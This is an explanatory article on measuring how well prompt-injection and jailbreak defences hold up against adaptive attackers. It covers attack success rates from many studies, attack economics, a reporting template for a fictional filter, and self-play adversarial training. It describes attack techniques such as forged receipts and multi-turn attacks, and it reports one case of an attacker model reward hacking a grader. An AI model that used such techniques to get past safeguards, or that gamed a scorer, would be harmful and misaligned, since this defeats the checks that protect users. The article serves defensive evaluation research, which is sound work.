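The new defence, SecOPD, trains the model to answer as it would have without the injection, and corrects it word by word instead of judging the answer as a whole. PISmith succeeded against it on 9.0% of examples, a large improvement over the previous defence, which the same attack had beaten. But 9.0% is a lower bound on an attacker's success rate. It comes from one adaptive method, which is known to stall and was run by the defence's own developers. Readers would need to know whether the attacker was still improving when its training stopped.

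He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences with several static attacks and six adaptive ones. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. On a small Qwen model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The increase is much smaller than in Nasr and colleagues' study, even though that study included all seven defences. It is hard to say why, because the models were smaller and some of the searches were different. Both studies' figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, so the smaller figures don't cast doubt on the larger ones.

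He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, which may exaggerate the increase. The small sample also limits what they can show about their own defence, which kept the success rate of each of the six attacks below 10%, or at most three successes in 40 cases. Three successes are 7.5%, but they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and attacks that nobody tried might succeed more often.

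### Defences outside the model

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack. Other defences use ordinary program code to limit what an agent can do. Some of these have the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left them out because the attacks would fail in most of their scenarios, however the injection was worded. But such a defence suits only some tasks, because an agent cannot plan every step in advance if the user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

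Evidence on the rest of this group is promising but thin. Progent checks each of the agent's actions against a list of rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But an attacker who knows about Progent can still send the static attacks, so the attacker's best option must succeed at least 4.2% of the time, apart from chance variation. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, a handwritten template, on a weak model, and they describe the result as one small data point.

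*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a longer test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample of everything an attacker might do, the true leak rate would almost certainly be below 0.03%. But they all came from one attacker, so the figure doesn't cover attackers that use other methods.

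### Counting successes correctly

A lower bound is only as reliable as the check that an attack worked. For agents, the check can be fairly objective, because a program can verify whether the agent sent the email or made the payment. Even so, the automatic check in Nasr and colleagues' contest was sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals. For jailbreaks, the check requires judging whether a piece of text is harmful, and evaluators usually use another model to do this.

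An adaptive attacker is more likely to exploit flaws in such a grader because it searches for whatever scores well. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the goal was to make the model produce a particular phrase. Their attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which raised the score without revealing anything about the defence. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

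Graders can also err in the defence's favour. Peng and colleagues found that their benchmark's official test, which looks for a certain string in the response, was unreliable. They used it only to pick candidates, then asked two models three times each whether the attack had worked, and counted a success only if all six answers were yes. If each answer had a 95% chance of recognising a real success, independently of the others, all six would be yes only 74% of the time. The loss was probably small, since attacks on the undefended model still had a 97.9% success rate under this rule. An evaluator can estimate both kinds of error by checking a random sample of the recorded successes and another of the recorded failures.

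### Running the test

The studies above suggest this order of work:

1. Write down a claim that a test could refute. It should state what the attacker can change, what the attacker sees, what counts as success and how often the defence is supposed to hold. Athalye and colleagues consider a claim convincing only if the attacker at least knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries.
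2. Fix the defence, and measure how many harmless tasks the system completes with and without it.
3. Run static attacks on the undefended system. If they rarely succeed there, find better ones before going on. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, provide a common platform for prompt injection with existing attacks, defences and benchmarks, which saves some of this work.
4. Read the defence's description and code, and list the assumptions it depends on. MELON, for example, assumes that an injection will have the same effect in both runs.
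5. Design an attack on each assumption. Give the search a score that rises as it gets closer and is highest only when the attack really works.
6. Run at least two different kinds of search, starting from the static attacks that did best, and then ask people to try. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they often know best where it is weak.
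7. Check the successes, and repeat them on fresh runs. The best of many attacks will have been partly lucky, so its first score is likely to be too high.
8. Combine the attacks goal by goal. If one attack achieves 40 goals out of 100, another achieves 30, and 10 of these are the same, an attacker who can try both achieves 60. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring image defences in this way, with the best attack for each image.
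9. Look for signs that the attack was weak, and if there are any, go back to step 5.
10. If anyone changes the defence after seeing the results, start again with an attacker who knows about the change. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which lose their value once a developer has used them to make improvements.

For step 9, Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack on an image classifier is not working properly. Each has a rough counterpart for language models:

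| Sign in a test of an image classifier | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks | Static attacks do better than the adaptive one |
| Attacks without access to the model's internals do better than attacks with it | An attacker who doesn't know the defence does better than one who does |
| Some attacks fail even with no limit on changes to the image | Some injections fail even if the attacker may also rewrite the user's request |
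| Random changes work where the search finds nothing | Random rewordings work where the search finds nothing |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success | Allowing more attempts or longer texts doesn't increase success |

The first sign appears in the tests of MetaSecAlign and Progent. The basic adaptive attack on MetaSecAlign had a success rate of 5.5%, compared with 28.9% for static attacks. For Progent, the rates were 2.6% for the adaptive attack and 4.2% for static attacks. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. In its developers' tests, accuracy was 80% under an attack with full access to the model, but 67% under adversarial examples made for a different model. The last sign appeared in Nasr and colleagues' search, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They expect that running several searches in parallel would break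 GPT-5 Mini more often than the rate in their table.

Two more signs from Yin and colleagues' work are a reward that stays at zero and attempts that become nearly identical. Both are easy to see in the training records, so developers who report a low success rate for a trained attacker can publish those records with it.

An attack can be weak even when none of these signs appear. After 2018, researchers commonly treated the five signs for image classifiers as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust only because the attack failed to find inputs that defeat it.

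## Setting the attacker's budget and reporting the result

An attack success rate depends on how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues reached rates above 90%, for example, but used far more computing power than a casual attacker would. Researchers studying spam and malware dealt with this by treating the attacker's strength as a variable. Biggio and colleagues plotted a classifier's performance against that strength, measured in one case by the maximum number of words a spammer may change. Unlike a single score, the curve shows whether a filter fails after two changes or after twenty.

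The number of attempts is a better measure of an attacker's strength against a language model than the number of changed words, because an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt with almost no effort.

### Two defences that both fail 1% of the time

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

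A defence can also have a 1% failure rate because it always fails on 1% of targets and never fails on the rest. (A target here is one attack goal in one setting, such as getting an assistant to forward a particular email.) A hundred attempts then break the same 1% of targets as a single attempt. A test on 1,000 targets would give these results:

| | Every target fails 1% of the time | 1% of targets always fail |
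|---|---|---|
| Successes with one attempt per target | about 10 | 10 |
| Successes with 100 attempts per target | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets broken at least once in 100 attempts | about 634 | 10 |
| Success rate when repeating an attack that worked | 1% | 100% |

The first two rows don't distinguish the cases, so neither a single attempt per target nor a success rate pooled over all attempts is enough. The evaluator has to record which target each success came from. The check in the last row takes the least work, only a few more attempts on the ten or so targets where the first attempt failed.

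Most real defences fall in between. If each target has its own fixed failure rate, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the attacker's success, because successes are concentrated on the weakest targets. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Comparing a measured rate with the formula therefore gives a rough idea of which effect is stronger.

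### Comparing the formula with real tests

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-reading agents on 1,024 tasks. Its attacker started with a fixed injection and revised it in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
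|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe++ | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

The Opus 4.5 figures look like those of a defence that protects some targets better than others. They fit a model in which 63% of targets fail on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37% never fail, which predicts 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other models would also fit these three figures, but their predictions for 1,000 attempts would differ, so a longer test could distinguish them.

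On BrowseSafe++, the fixed injections make GPT-5.5 look about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5. After adapting, the attacker breaks GPT-5.5 on more than twice as many tasks. The result also depends on the mix of goals. Adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.6% of the time when the goal was to change the agent's answer, but only 7.9% of the time when it was to make the agent change something in an application.

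Letting an attacker adapt doesn't guarantee that it learns from its earlier attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacking model that had ten turns to jailbreak its target and could see its earlier attempts. In initial experiments, it did worse than the formula predicted for ten fresh repetitions of its first turn. An evaluator who runs a multi-round attack should make the same comparison, because a higher success rate may come only from having more tries.

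### Fifteen rounds on 21 scenarios

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how an attacker's success grows over repeated rounds. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a task such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every scenario and pairing, 945 in total. The attacker had access to its earlier attempts, the defending model's replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the defending model had no record of earlier rounds. A battle ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds.

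The last column, calculated from their counts, is the number of attempts per success for an attacker who gives up after that many rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 315 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% | about 80 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | about 96 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% | about 106 |
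| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 122 |

The 11.4% success rate isn't an upper limit, because the rate was still rising when the battles ended. Attempts were most productive with a limit of three rounds, so an attacker with many possible targets would do better to move on early than to persist with each one.

If every round had succeeded at the first-round rate of 0.3%, the formula would give 4.7% after 15 rounds. But three successes are too few for a reliable comparison, since a true first-round rate of 0.9% would give 12.7%. A separate experiment on three scenarios is better evidence that the attackers learned. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none of 36.

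The attacker's win rate also depends on whether the defending model remembers earlier rounds. In another experiment, the attacker won 57% of battles against a model without that memory and 31% against one with it. The 57% figure is the relevant one for a product where an attacker can open a new conversation.

The overall rates also average over large differences between scenarios. In one, a coding assistant had another user's password in its context. Attackers got it, or a marker planted beside it, from Opus in 30 of 60 battles, from GPT-5.4 in 6 and from Gemini in 3. In another, a model decided which papers a conference should accept, and attackers fooled Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

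Even the ranking of the models depends on what counts as a success. The main scoring rules did not count forbidden text in some parts of the output, such as inside a refusal. When Jain and colleagues counted it anywhere in the output, the success rate of attacks rose from 7.9% to 15.2% for Opus and from 9.5% to 10.8% for GPT-5.4, so Opus went from the lower rate to the higher one. Under either way of counting, the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

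### One technique can account for the whole increase

Cisco found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant to single-turn attacks, which succeeded 2.2% and 2.7% of the time. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 24.7% against GPT-5.4.

An increase like this can come mostly from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on AI agents that make payments, first in a single message and then over several turns. Attacks using forged receipts went from 1 success in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. The other five categories together went from 9 successes to 18, in more than 30,000 attempts each time. Blocking forged receipts would remove most of the multi-turn risk in this test, but the total alone would not show that. The paper therefore recommends reporting results by technique.

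### What counts as an attempt

Some evaluators report how many attempts the first success took. *SIR* (2026) does this for two methods of attacking agents that operate a computer, allowing each method ten attempts per task. The newer method, also called SIR, needed about half as many attempts as the older one, MUZZLE.

The average number of attempts covers only the tasks that each method eventually broke, so it can mislead on its own. A defence that fails on one task in 100, at the first attempt, has an average of 1. A defence that fails on all 100 tasks at the second attempt has an average of 2 and looks stronger. Plotting the share of tasks broken after each attempt avoids the problem.

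Attackers can also do much of their work before they contact the target. MUZZLE queries a bare language model many times before each try on the real agent, and another method, StepJack, finishes all ten of its rounds of refinement in advance. A limit on attempts against the target doesn't restrict this preparation, so an evaluator should report the amount of preparation separately.

### When an attack pays

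The 2004 spammer used a disguise only if it cost less than the gain from delivery. When success is uncertain, the gain has to be multiplied by its probability. An attacker who gains V from a success and pays c for each attempt makes a profit on average if

pV > c, or p > c/V

Suppose a success is worth $100 and an attempt costs $2 in computing, labour and lost accounts. The attacker then needs a success rate above 2% to profit. If a defence fails independently on 1% of attempts, the attacker loses an average of $1 per attempt. This defence deters anyone who attacks for money, even though at least one of 100 attempts would probably succeed.

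When some targets are more resistant than others, the attacker also has to decide when to give up on one, because each failure makes it more likely that the target is a resistant one. In the model fitted to the Opus 4.5 figures, an attacker with c/V = 1% should give up on a target after 31 failures, and will break 57% of targets within that limit. An attacker with c/V = 5% shouldn't start, since the first attempt succeeds only 4.7% of the time. An evaluator with a rough estimate of c/V can use it to choose how many attempts to test.

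The defender can raise c by closing accounts, but only if the detector rarely flags harmless messages. Suppose it flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages, and the defender closes an account after three flags. An attacker gets an attack past the detector before the account is closed on 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% of accounts, so one success takes about 34 accounts on average. But an honest customer who sends 100 messages has an 8% chance of losing the account. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, that chance would be about 0.015%.

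Attackers can also reuse what they find. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs three times against each of their three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials on the other two. If the search costs S and the attacker uses the result on N victims, the condition becomes

p > c/V + S/(NV)

Here p is the success rate of the finished attack. With enough victims, the cost of the search hardly matters.

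This kind of deterrence doesn't work on attackers who aren't after money, or who value success far more than the owner assumed. The owner's loss can also be much larger than V. A thief might sell a stolen customer list for a few hundred dollars, while the leak costs the company millions.

### What developers report in their system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives prompt injection results by type of product, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. Against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A reader who saw only the coding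 result could not judge the risk to the computer-operating agent.

Later cards report much lower rates. For Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Readers need to know what this percentage counts. If attackers broke 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model is very resistant. But if 0.41% of single attempts worked, and attempts are independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

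The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios attackers might use, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

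These results suggest real progress, but they come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Anthropic has since released newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a November 2026 card that again has a section on prompt injection.

### Competitions, bounties and expert time

Public competitions bring in a wider range of methods than a single team would try. Jain and colleagues ran one in March and April 2026, where participants wrote programs to attack or defend the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The finals had 18,422 battles of up to ten rounds each. Attackers won 3,439 (19.6%) of the 17,584 battles in which the defending program did not crash or time out.

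With the same model throughout, attack success rates ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% depending on the defence. The defence with the lowest rate had failed to run in about half of its battles, so its score is hard to interpret. The next best let through 8.5% of attacks and passed 97.8% of harmless tasks at the first try, compared with 29.6% and 97.1% for the organisers' basic defence. The better defence therefore doesn't seem to have stopped more attacks by refusing more often, although the harmless tasks came from different scenarios and may have used other versions of the programs.

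In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report successful attacks. An unclaimed reward is evidence of robustness only if readers know how many people tried, for how long, and whether the payment was worth their time. The result also depends on who decides what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over outputs that a researcher presented as evidence of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The rest might still have qualified under a rule that counts any answer the model should have refused.

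The UK government's AI Security Institute measures an attacker's effort in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of leading models, in which testers looked for universal jailbreaks, or general ways around a model's safety rules. UKTN (2025) reports that the time needed to find one rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, but that every system tested remained vulnerable.

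At $100 an hour for expert time, the search would once have cost a few tens of dollars and would now cost several hundred. That may deter someone who wants a single answer, but it is a small expense for a group that can reuse the jailbreak many times, because it is S in the formula above. The figure also depends on the testers' skill and tools, so it can fall without any change to the model.

### A reporting template

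*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the defence, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success takes one harmful response or a completed task. *ADVERSA* (2026) adds that when several models judge success, evaluators should report how often those models disagree. The form below combines these items with the measures discussed above. It is filled in with invented figures for Larch, a fictional filter that screens incoming mail for an AI email assistant.

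| Item | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | With 100 automated attempts per task and 40 hours of expert work, an outsider can get private data forwarded in at most 10% of tasks |
| System | Larch 1.2 with one named assistant model, unchanged during the test |
| Permitted changes | Any text in one email; no attachments |
| Attacker's knowledge | Larch's code and design, but not its training data |
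| Feedback | The assistant's reply and whether Larch blocked the email; no scores |
| Memory | The attacker keeps a record of all attempts; the assistant starts afresh each time |
| Success criterion | The data reach the attacker's inbox; a program checks this, and a person confirmed every success |
| Preparation | 60 hours of work and $900 of computing on a copy of the system |
| Automated search, 200 tasks | Broken after 1 attempt: 0.5%; after 10: 6%; after 30: 10%; after 100: 13%, still rising |
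| Same search without Larch | Broken after 1 attempt: 18%; after 100: 85% |
| Expert work | Five people, 8 hours each, broke 6 tasks that the search had not |
| Combined result | 32 of 200 tasks, or 16% (95% confidence interval 12% to 22%) |
| Results by technique | Impersonating a colleague: 21 tasks; all others: 11 |
| Repeats | The search's 26 successful emails, sent five times each, worked in 91 of 130 trials (70%) |
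| False positives | 24 of 6,000 harmless emails blocked (0.4%); harmless tasks completed fell from 91% to 89% |
| Attacker's break-even point | At $0.50 per attempt, $81 per success when stopping after 10 attempts per task and $346 when making all 100, not counting preparation |
| Not tested | Attachments, calendar invitations, attacks spread over several emails |
| Conclusion | The claim is false. Larch greatly reduces successful attacks but does not meet the 10% limit |

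## Training attacker and defender against each other

Developers whose filter fails an adaptive test can train it on the attacks that got through. They can also keep an attacker running throughout training, so that the model always meets attacks aimed at its latest version. This is adversarial training, and Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in work on image classifiers published in 2018:

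min over w of the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w is the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label and δ a change from the attacker's action set. The inner maximum gives the attacker's best response to w, and the outer minimum gives the weights that do best against that response. Solving both exactly would give a minimax strategy with a known worst case. In practice, developers alternate between the two steps, as Tong and colleagues did with their PDF detectors.

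### How alternation can miss the equilibrium

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that alternating between attacker and defender doesn't always lead to the game's solution, even for a linear classifier. In the paper's zero-sum game, the attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if its average in each class is no further than ε from zero, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse what it indicates.

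In one of their experiments, each non-robust feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. Following one such feature in the first class gives this pattern:

| Round | Classifier's weight on the feature | Attacker's shift | Average after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 |

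Each time the defender retrains, it reverses the weight, and the attacker then reverses the shift. Words gained and lost their usefulness in a similar way in the repeated spam game.

An equilibrium does exist, and its classifier is unique and ignores every non-robust feature. The attack that sustains it is milder than the strongest one available. It shifts the feature by exactly 0.01, so the average is zero in both classes and the classifier has nothing to learn from it. An attacker who always makes the largest change overshoots, and the classifier can use the feature again with the sign reversed. (Pinot and colleagues' proof that no such equilibrium exists without randomisation assumes an attacker who avoids unnecessary changes, which this one doesn't.)

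The experiment had about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Because the best attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, Balcan and colleagues could put it into the training objective and choose the weights with the attacker's response in mind, as a Stackelberg leader would. The resulting classifier had 70% accuracy with or without an attack.

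More thorough retraining can make alternation worse. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods did about equally well when the classifier took one small training step per round. With two steps, the alternating version's accuracy under attack fell by about 10 points, and with three it fell by almost 20. Small steps probably help because they stop the classifier from switching completely to the opposite answer.

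Adversarial training has still produced some of the few image classifiers that have withstood adaptive attacks. The proof covers linear classifiers with many non-robust features and players who choose their exact best responses. But nobody has a formula for the best attack on a language model, so developers have to alternate between training the attacker and the defender, or take small steps, without knowing whether they are approaching an equilibrium.

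In theory, averaging strategies over all rounds can help, because for some learning rules in zero-sum games the average approaches equilibrium even though the latest strategies keep cycling. In the two-trick game, for example, a filter that keeps switching between A and B checks for each half the time, which is the equilibrium mix. But developers normally release only the latest model, which doesn't use the averaged strategy.

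### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single language model to play both sides of a jailbreak game. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, goes as follows:

1. As the attacker, the model receives a plain request and rewrites it. A harmful request should look innocent but stay harmful, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
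2. As the defender, the model replies. It reasons privately in both roles, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they scored above the average for their role, and less likely if they scored below it. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

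The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r for doing the opposite. The main outcomes are:

| Request | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r |

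The attacker's score is the negative of this. Both roles also get a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the nature of the original request.

The paper's theorem concerns a simpler game, in which an unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and any other safe reply scores between 0 and 1. It states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. The proof compares what each player could get by deviating:

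- The defender could refuse everything and score 0. Deviating can't help at equilibrium, so the defender's equilibrium score must be at least 0.
- Suppose the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. Since the attacker can't gain by deviating either, no such prompt exists.

The attraction of this argument is that it covers prompts the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

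### What the theorem needs

The equilibrium doesn't have to be exact. If neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, the defender scores at least −ε overall and at least −2ε on any single prompt. An unsafe reply scores −1, so the conclusion still holds for any ε below 0.5. But establishing ε requires knowing how well the attacker's best response does, and an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on that.

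The proof also assumes that each prompt has a fixed reply, whereas language models' replies are usually partly random. With random replies, the equilibrium limits only the average score on each prompt. Suppose that refusal is the best reply to the prompts the attacker sends, so the equilibrium score is 0. On some other prompt, the defender could give a perfect answer, scoring 1, half the time and an unsafe one, scoring −1, the other half. The average would be 0, so the attacker would gain nothing by switching to that prompt. If an unsafe reply scored −L instead, the largest unsafe share compatible with equilibrium would be 1/(L + 1), or 1% for L = 99.

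"Safe" here means that the reward model rates the reply as safe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked whether their gains came from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes. A model trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard, and attack success also fell in tests with other judges. This is good evidence that the gains are real. The theorem, however, requires a judge that is right about every prompt and reply, including those an attacker chooses to fool it.

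The proof also requires that the attacker be able to send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites a given request in a single message. It earns a bonus for keeping the request's meaning and is penalised for writing text very unlike what the starting model would usually produce. If the attacker can't write a particular dangerous prompt, the second step of the proof doesn't rule that prompt out.

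Finally, the theorem does not require the defender to be useful. If refusal is the best possible reply to even one prompt, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything. The real training game includes harmless requests and the r term to prevent this. These additions also change the proof, because refusing everything now guarantees only h − r. The argument still works if h is larger than r, since an unsafe reply then scores at most r − h, which is negative.

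Liu, Jiang and colleagues instead treat the additional aims in their training game as limits on the strategies each player may use, and conclude that the theorem applies unchanged. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out a defender that refuses everything. The first step of the proof relies on such a defender. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender replies safely to every prompt, but the paper doesn't show that one exists.

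### What self-play achieved

The table shows results before and after Self-RedTeam training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of jailbreaks. PAIR uses an attacking model that revises its prompt after each reply, and X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns. The last column covers harmless requests phrased to look harmful.

| Model | WildJailbreak success | PAIR success | X-Teaming success | Harmless requests answered |
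|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | Not reported | Not reported | 98.4% → 93.6% |

These are substantial improvements with little extra refusal, but the models are far from safe on every prompt. X-Teaming still succeeds most of the time, probably because the attacker had only one turn during training. That test used only 50 harmful requests, so the drop from 88% to 80% is four requests and could be chance.

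The paper's headline claim that attack success falls by up to 95% matches the result for plain harmful requests to Llama, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The reductions for jailbreaks are smaller.

During training, the judge rated nearly 100% of the defender's replies harmless, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that training was heading towards the safe equilibrium. Their own comparison shows why that figure is weak evidence. A defender trained only on fixed attacks reached near-perfect scores even faster, but did worse on most jailbreaks from outside its training. For the 14B model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. (Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality.)

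Self-play probably helped by producing more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks under self-play.

### Separate models and different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum rewards. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two models.

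Their objection to zero-sum rewards is that they make the attacker's task too easy. The simplified scores below show why, for a harmful request:

| Reply | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, relevant alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker in a zero-sum game gains as much when the defender responds with gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker only when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful.

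This objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, gibberish in reply to a harmful request gives the defender h − r. The attacker would still do better with a harmful answer, which gives the defender −h − r. Harmless requests would be the bigger problem, because gibberish would earn the defender the full h + r.

AdvGame also replaces numerical scores with comparisons, because judge models compare two replies more reliably than they score one. The attacker writes two versions of each request, the defender writes two replies to each version, and a judge picks the better of each pair. For a winning reply y₁ and a losing reply y₂, the defender's training minimises

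−log σ( β·log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β·log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

π is the probability the current model gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the winner over the loser more strongly than the starting model did. The attacker trains the same way. A running average of recent versions of each model generates the requests and replies, which makes training more stable.

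Because both models pay a penalty for moving away from their starting points, the idealised game has a unique equilibrium, as the email games did with strong enough penalties. But the penalty also prevents unsafe replies from disappearing completely. At equilibrium, the probability of a reply is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where R is its reward. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, giving a safe reply a reward 1 higher than an unsafe one multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. If the two were equally likely at the start, the unsafe reply would still appear about once in 22,000 tries.

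Paulus and colleagues tested both methods with adaptive attacks. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of attack at once. GCG uses the model's gradient and often produces unreadable text. The last column again covers harmless requests phrased to look harmful.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's own attacker | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% | 100.0% |
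| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% | 72.8% |
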